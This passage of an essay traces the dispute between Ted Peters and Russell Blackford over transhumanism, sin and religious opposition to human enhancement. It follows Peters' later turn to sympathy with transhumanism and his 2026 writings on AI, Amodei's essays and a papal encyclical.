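Walker reaches his conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. To give up genetic engineering, people would have to destroy the knowledge and the equipment everywhere. He compares this with Prohibition in the United States, which failed partly because the knowledge and simple equipment for brewing were widely available, and he expects few countries to disarm genetically without good assurances that the others will. The second option, to keep developing technology but forbid its use on human beings, would leave dangerous tools with the people we have now. In a passage that Verdoux quotes,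 Walker says that fears of misuse come down to fears of "stupidity or viciousness". He therefore concludes that the best candidates to lead civilisation through the danger are "the brightest and most virtuous: posthumans".

Walker supports transhumanism because he thinks people are bad, which is a clear counterexample to Peters' thesis, though Peters could not have read Walker's argument in 2008. The two disagree about the cure. Walker assumes that virtue, like intelligence, has deep roots in biology, so changing people's biology could improve their character. Peters' view of sin implies that it could not, because more intelligent beings would have the same will and greater means to act on it. As leaders, they would hold the power over humans that he expects to end in tyranny. Their designers would also be sinners, and would decide which traits to count as virtues. Szymański notes that Walker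 himself compares transhumanism to earlier social experiments, including the discouraging precedents of European colonialism and the attempt to create a new man under Stalin.

Still, Peters has a better argument against enhancing intelligence than against enhancing virtue. His 2019 paper treats intelligence as the highest transhumanist value, whereas Walker wants to enhance character as well. If a treatment made people reliably less cruel, Peters could say, consistently with his theology, that they remained estranged from God, but they would be less likely to release a virus. Peters asserts that no technological enhancement can heal the human will, but he gives no evidence that biology has no effect on cruelty.

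A critic in The New Atlantis attacked Walker without appealing to sin. The critic considered Walker's argument nearly a tautology, since wiser and better beings, if the project produces them, will do wiser and better things. The critic also doubted that humans would recognise posthuman virtue, any more than a cat understands why its owner gives it less food than it wants. Walker had written that posthumans "probably won't have much more capacity for evil than we have", and the critic replied that neuroscience may open up new ways of causing pain. Peters might have said much of this, which supports Blackford's remark that similar claims could have been made on secular grounds.

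### Constant watchfulness

Although Peters emphasizes sin, he recommends that research continue, provided that researchers keep up a "constant watchfulness" against misuse. Near the end of his essay he writes that "we should move forward" without presuming that progress in every respect is "inevitable or guaranteed".

Blackford agreed with all of it. In the 2008 comment, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished, he called the advice "perfectly sensible" and said it was his own view. He cited the novelist William Gibson's line that the street finds its own uses for things, and added that people who want to ban a technology because of some imagined misuse should remember it too. He inferred from this agreement that Peters had not produced a critique of transhumanism at all.

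A defender of Peters can reply that Blackford has confused the advice with the reasons for it. Two engineers may both recommend inspecting a bridge every year, one because that is the usual interval and the other because she thinks the builders used bad steel. Whether her criticism of the builders is right depends on the steel, even if everyone agrees to yearly inspections. Similarly, Peters criticizes what transhumanists assume about people, and their willingness to be careful doesn't show whether they assume too much.

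Peters' advice is open to an objection that Blackford didn't make. Peters leaves the watching to the researchers, who have careers and employers to think about. They would be poor judges of their own work by his own account of human nature. His thesis includes no outside inspector and no discovery that should make them stop.

The defender has a stronger argument in the word "constant". Blackford says the warning can stand "without any theological scaffolding", and as advice to a laboratory it can. But if only grace can change the will, the watching can never stop, whatever technology achieves. Walker hopes for posthumans virtuous enough to lead everyone else to safety. Blackford's essential idea includes beneficial changes to any human trait, so it leaves room for that hope. Peters would want somebody to keep watching the posthumans. A transhumanist could agree, but would then have much less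 reason to expect, as Walker does, that creating them would make anyone safer.

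## Whether religion opposes enhancement, and Peters' position since 2011

In 2008 Peters told transhumanists that they were wrong to expect churches to oppose enhancement research, though a theologian's warnings about sin in the laboratory may suggest such opposition. Blackford replied that they had good reason to expect it. The two men talked past each other more plainly here than on any other subject, because Peters was describing what Christian faith teaches, while Blackford was predicting what churches would do.

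### What faith teaches and what churches do

Peters complained that transhumanists assume religion will put "roadblocks" in their way because they think believers are "old fashioned, out of date, Luddite" and opposed to change. Blackford quoted the passage in the comment that the IEET republished. Against this assumption, Peters cited Isaiah 43:19, in which God is about to do a new thing, and Revelation 21:5, in which God makes all things new. He added that Christian hospitals use advanced technology to care for patients. If a theologian did criticise a transhumanist, he wrote, it "would not be in defense of what has been", but because transhumanists expect technology to do what only God can do.

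In his reply for Metanexus, Blackford granted nearly all of the theology. He said that even the crudest fundamentalists value being born again and look forward to the end of the present order, and he was willing to suppose that the correct Christian position permits enhancement. But Peters was trying to reassure people about what would happen, and that depends on "which views are well positioned to exert political influence". Peters had not surveyed what theologians think. A bishop who longs for the new Jerusalem can still lobby against gene editing, and a hospital that buys the latest scanners may refuse to prescribe contraceptives.

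Blackford is right that two verses cannot show how churches will behave. But he passes over part of Peters' complaint, which was about the motive that transhumanists attribute to believers. A Christian who opposes enhancement because she thinks its supporters worship technology is not a Luddite, though her motive makes little difference to a researcher whose funding she helps to block.

### Blackford's examples, and some better ones

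Blackford supported his prediction with "widespread historical opposition" to anaesthesia and the contraceptive pill. For contraception he cites *Humanae Vitae*, Pope Paul VI's 1968 encyclical. This is a good precedent because the teaching is official, the Catholic Church still holds it, and the pill resembles an enhancement in that healthy women take it to change how their bodies work. The anaesthesia example adds little to his case because he cites no source and doesn't say who the opponents were, how many there were, or whether any church adopted their view.

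Blackford also widened the category of religious resistance to include supposedly secular arguments, such as the philosopher Michael Sandel's case against enhancement, which describes life as a gift. Blackford thinks such arguments make little sense without theological assumptions. He may be right, but counting Sandel makes religious opposition look larger than it is.

Peters' own career offered a clearer case. In *The Future of Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, a talk from about 2014, Peters, a Lutheran theologian, said he had worked for a number of years as an ethical consultant to Geron, the company he credited with isolating human embryonic stem cells. Many other Christians, notably the Catholic Church, opposed research on these cells because it destroys embryos.

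In 2019 Peters supplied further evidence against his own reassurance. His article on the ebullient transhumanist quotes *Communion and Stewardship*, a Vatican study, which Peters takes to mean that changing our inherited genetic identity is "radically immoral". This slightly overstates the quoted passage, which applies those words to producing an "infrahuman being", a creature less than human. But the passage also says that a person's biological uniqueness "cannot be instrumentalized in order to improve some of these characteristics", which is clearly an objection to genetic enhancement. Peters then asked whether religious people would find transhumanist promises repellent and answered, "No. At least not in every case", a position Blackford could have accepted in 2009.

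### Believers who joined

The best evidence for Peters comes from religious people who call themselves transhumanists. An anonymous reader of *Transhumanist theology* mentioned the Mormon Transhumanist Association in a comment in July 2008. Lincoln Cannon, one of the association's leading thinkers, holds that humanity "should learn how to be God", meaning that people should raise one another up as compassionate creators. Cannon thinks Mormons are already halfway to transhumanism, since they believe in an embodied God and expect people to become divine through practical effort.

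The Christian Transhumanist Association is more cautious. Micah Redding, whom Peters calls its prophet and apologist, describes a conversation in which Christians might come to see technology as an expression of the image of God in humans. There are also Buddhist and Unitarian versions, whose spokesmen are Michael LaTorra and James Hughes. Both had already written about transhumanism from inside the movement, so the dispute of 2008 and 2009 was never simply between believers and atheists.

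These people show that faith does not require anyone to reject enhancement. But they are not evidence that churches won't oppose it, because people who join a transhumanist association have already made up their minds, and neither association speaks for a church. *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics*, which Peters edited with Arvin Gouw and Brian Patrick Green, offers a somewhat fairer sample. In *Religious Transhumanism Resources*, Peters (2022) sorted the volume's traditions by whether they would buy a ticket on the transhumanist train. An evangelical, a Buddhist, a Unitarian Universalist and a Mormon bought one. A Jewish scholar and a Lutheran refused, and a Roman Catholic and a Methodist were "still fumbling with their wallets".

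Green, the Catholic, seems to have been less undecided. He called his chapter "A Roman Catholic View: Technological Progress? Yes. Transhumanism? No." He would support transhumanists insofar as they extend healthy life and help people to pursue truth, the common good and union with God. This would worry a transhumanist who wants to upload her mind much more than one who wants a drug against ageing. Tirosh-Samuelson, the Jewish scholar whose workshop had started the exchange, rejects transhumanism because she thinks it treats biological humanity as having no right to exist.

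### From critic to sympathiser

The 2011 book contains no response from Peters to Blackford, and none was found elsewhere. Peters' 2019 article and a 2023 column cite the 2011 printing of his essay without mentioning the reply that follows it in the book. He also continued to treat Simon Young as a representative transhumanist, although Blackford had said that Young spoke only for himself. Young appears in the 2019 article, the 2023 column, a 2024 article and a 2026 post.

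In the talk of about 2014, Peters also kept much of his original argument. He repeated that evolution has no built-in direction, contrasted futurum with adventus, and again used the example of computer viruses, adding graffiti. He reported Kurzweil's answer that good programmers will have to stay smarter than the virus writers, and took this as an admission that human nature will not change.

His tone was friendly, though. He said he liked people with big ideas and was not frightened by Prometheanism, the ambition to seize powers that belong to the gods. He was willing to bet that transhumanists would not deliver utopia, but hoped they would "give it their best shot", since the by-products might be useful in medicine.

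Peters thought at that time that transhumanism resembled a new religious movement in some ways but not in others. It looked religious because its followers hoped to transcend the present, expected science to fix everything that is broken, and might ask today's humans to sacrifice themselves for more intelligent descendants. But it had no central guru and no real worship. By 2019 he had dropped most of his reservations and called transhumanism "a disguised religion" with a dogma about evolution, a saving power in enhanced intelligence, and a heaven of its own. He wrote that adding Buddhism or Mormonism to it was like salting the sea, since it was already religious.

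Peters' main charge in 2008 was naivety, which a person can correct by becoming better informed. Calling transhumanism a rival religion is a bigger change than it looks, because it means transhumanism competes with Christianity for people's trust. Peters opened the 2019 article by saying that Jesus Christ had a new rival. The label also raises a difficulty for him, because if a worldview with a purpose, a hope and a highest value is enough to make a religion, many political movements are religions too, and the word does little to distinguish transhumanism from them.

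Peters' other main point in 2019 was that a theologian should rank love above the intelligence that transhumanists prize. In the earlier talk, he had described meeting James Ledford, a Christian transhumanist who said that love ranks above intelligence because people can use intelligence for good or evil. Any Christian might say this, so Peters need not have learned it from Ledford. But at least one transhumanist did not hold the ranking that Peters attributed to the movement.

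In the 2019 article, Peters also wrote that no computer could interpret words whose meaning depends on context or "leap to insight", and that none had agency, goals or a sense of self. AI systems can now do the first two, and they also work for long stretches toward goals that people give them. A 2026 post by Peters contains a small example of the first. He tells how his son asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about putting TOSTR on the number plate of a car called Toaster, and Claude explained why people would still read it as "toaster", especially if they knew the joke. People still dispute whether there is "nobody home" in such a system. The argument about love does not depend on any of this, because Peters was warning about what greater intelligence would do without love.

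In January 2020 Peters called himself a transhumanist sympathiser and added that a realistic transhumanist zeal "would be great". Blackford had urged him in 2008 to take almost exactly this position, as a friend of the movement and a "friendly critic" of particular people and ideas. Nothing suggests that Peters was following his advice. He and his two co-editors had spent years meeting transhumanists in the San Francisco Bay Area, and getting to know them may have made him more sympathetic when Blackford's arguments had not.

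### Transhumanist Christianity

The 2022 volume grew out of a project called "Theologians Testing Transhumanism", in which the three editors asked whether transhumanism was idolatrous and whether its advocates were naive about human nature. They were astonished by how many religious people wanted to join the movement. To Peters, this seemed "like a bank manager welcoming the robbers". In 2008 he had told transhumanists not to expect hostility from believers, but now believers' enthusiasm puzzled him. The two reactions are compatible if believers can accept the technology but reject the worldview, a position he then tried to work out.

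His solution was to swap the noun and the adjective. In *Religious Transhumanism 9* (2023), a column for Patheos, he argued that secular technologists "own the cultural patent" on transhumanism and that nobody can make their worldview Christian. But Christians can add technological plans to their own vision of how human beings should change. He recommended a critique of transhumanism, "but, not categorical rejection".

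Peters developed the idea at length in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* (2024). He argued that the noun "bears the weight" in "Christian transhumanism", so the transhumanist movement would set the terms. In transhumanist Christianity, Christians would look over what transhumanists offer and take whatever serves the Christian mission. They would thank God for human creativity, treat technology only as a means, and remain realistic about sin.

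The case against the older name is weak. Peters writes that Christian transhumanism could not exist because some defining elements of transhumanism "might turn out to be irreconcilable" with Christian teaching, but that doesn't show that they are irreconcilable. He also says that the Christian Transhumanist Association's agenda "maps a healthy path forward", which is odd if its members' position is impossible. Wesley J. Smith, whom the article quotes, is more consistent. He thinks nobody can be a Christian transhumanist, because transhumanists are materialists who expect to achieve immortality for themselves, and he doesn't think changing the word order helps.

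Benedikt Paul Göcke, a German theologian, defends a "moderate" transhumanism. He thinks it morally valuable to use applied science to increase human physical and mental capacities, provided that people remain free moral agents and nobody tries to replace humans with posthumans. Peters writes that he largely endorses this, though he finds too little in it about sin. Göcke's proposal is very close to Blackford's essential idea, with two of its limits specified. Peters had favoured developing enhancing technologies since 2008, but he had now accepted a version of the idea under the name of transhumanism.

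### Amodei, dignity and the pope

By 2026 Peters was writing mostly about AI, which had replaced the genetics and nanotechnology of his original argument. In *Technological Salvation?*, a post in a Substack series, Peters (2026) arranges the debate as thesis, antithesis and synthesis. The thesis is that AI will bring utopia and transhumanism will bring everlasting life. The antithesis comes from traditional believers, who see this as idolatry and call for repentance. In the synthesis, theologians accept technology as a gift from God and use it for God's purposes, which is close to what Peters recommended in 2024.

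Peters' example of the thesis is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The post's most hopeful lines, about the defeat of most diseases and people "moved to tears" as old ideals come true, are quoted from Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", but the talk of a utopian city on a hill is Peters' own. Amodei's passage begins with "if", and it doesn't mention uploading minds or replacing *Homo sapiens*. Peters sets it beside Young and the biologist E. O. Wilson as parts of one thesis, so Blackford's complaint about composites applies equally here. To his credit, Peters adds that Amodei published a second essay in January 2026, on what might go wrong, and that its warnings belong with the antithesis. Because Amodei has written about both the hopes and the dangers, he is not a good example of someone who has forgotten that people misuse things.

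*Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente*, another post from 2026, is a debate, and Peters did not write most of it. His guest, Sanz de la Fuente, defends the proposition that society should support AI for enhancing humanity and even for generating a posthuman species. She does so without any faith in progress. She thinks dehumanising others is an old human habit that neither superintelligence nor biotechnology will cure. She suggests giving AI a limited dignity, different from human dignity, so that programmers and users would stop and think about how they treat it.

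Peters wrote only the introduction and the closing rebuttal. He distinguishes dignity as an excellence, which some have more of than others, from the inborn dignity that every person has equally and that supports human rights. If dignity depended on excellence, enhanced beings could outrank ordinary people. He therefore declines to give up the inherited idea of inborn dignity for "a transhumanist FanDuel bet" (FanDuel is a betting company). Although his guest had not asked for human dignity to be reduced, she had attacked the human-centred view that he thinks it rests on, so his worry has some basis. This objection differs from the 2008 one because it would apply even if the posthumans were perfectly good.

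Both writers were responding to *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical that Pope Leo XIV dated 15 May 2026 and released ten days later. Leo criticises transhumanism and posthumanism as well as the misuse of AI, and fears that their supporters will justify "necessary sacrifices" by the weakest to improve the species. He does not reject technology as such. The legal website Lawfare called the encyclical "anti-centralized-power" rather than anti-technology when advertising a discussion of it. Leo even writes that Christians have always held that human beings "are called to self-transcendence", through love. *On the Magnificence of Humanity* (2026), a Christian transhumanist response, welcomes that sentence but doubts that the pope's Christian humanism has the intellectual tools for a digital age, and thinks that Christian transhumanism does. The encyclical supports Peters' claim about what faith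 teaches, since the pope objects to transhumanism without defending the past.

Blackford's claim about influence holds up at least as well, and Peters has strengthened it. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, written for the organisation AI and Faith (2026), he applauds the encyclical and asks legislators and business leaders everywhere to listen to the Vatican, though not to let it legislate. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Ahmed Khater* (2026), he agrees "enthusiastically" that religious and governmental authorities should help to frame public policy on AI. This fills a gap in his 2008 advice, which left researchers to monitor themselves, and gives transhumanists a reason to take religious opposition seriously. Peters would call the resulting policies guardrails, but a transhumanist who wants to create posthumans may see them as roadblocks.
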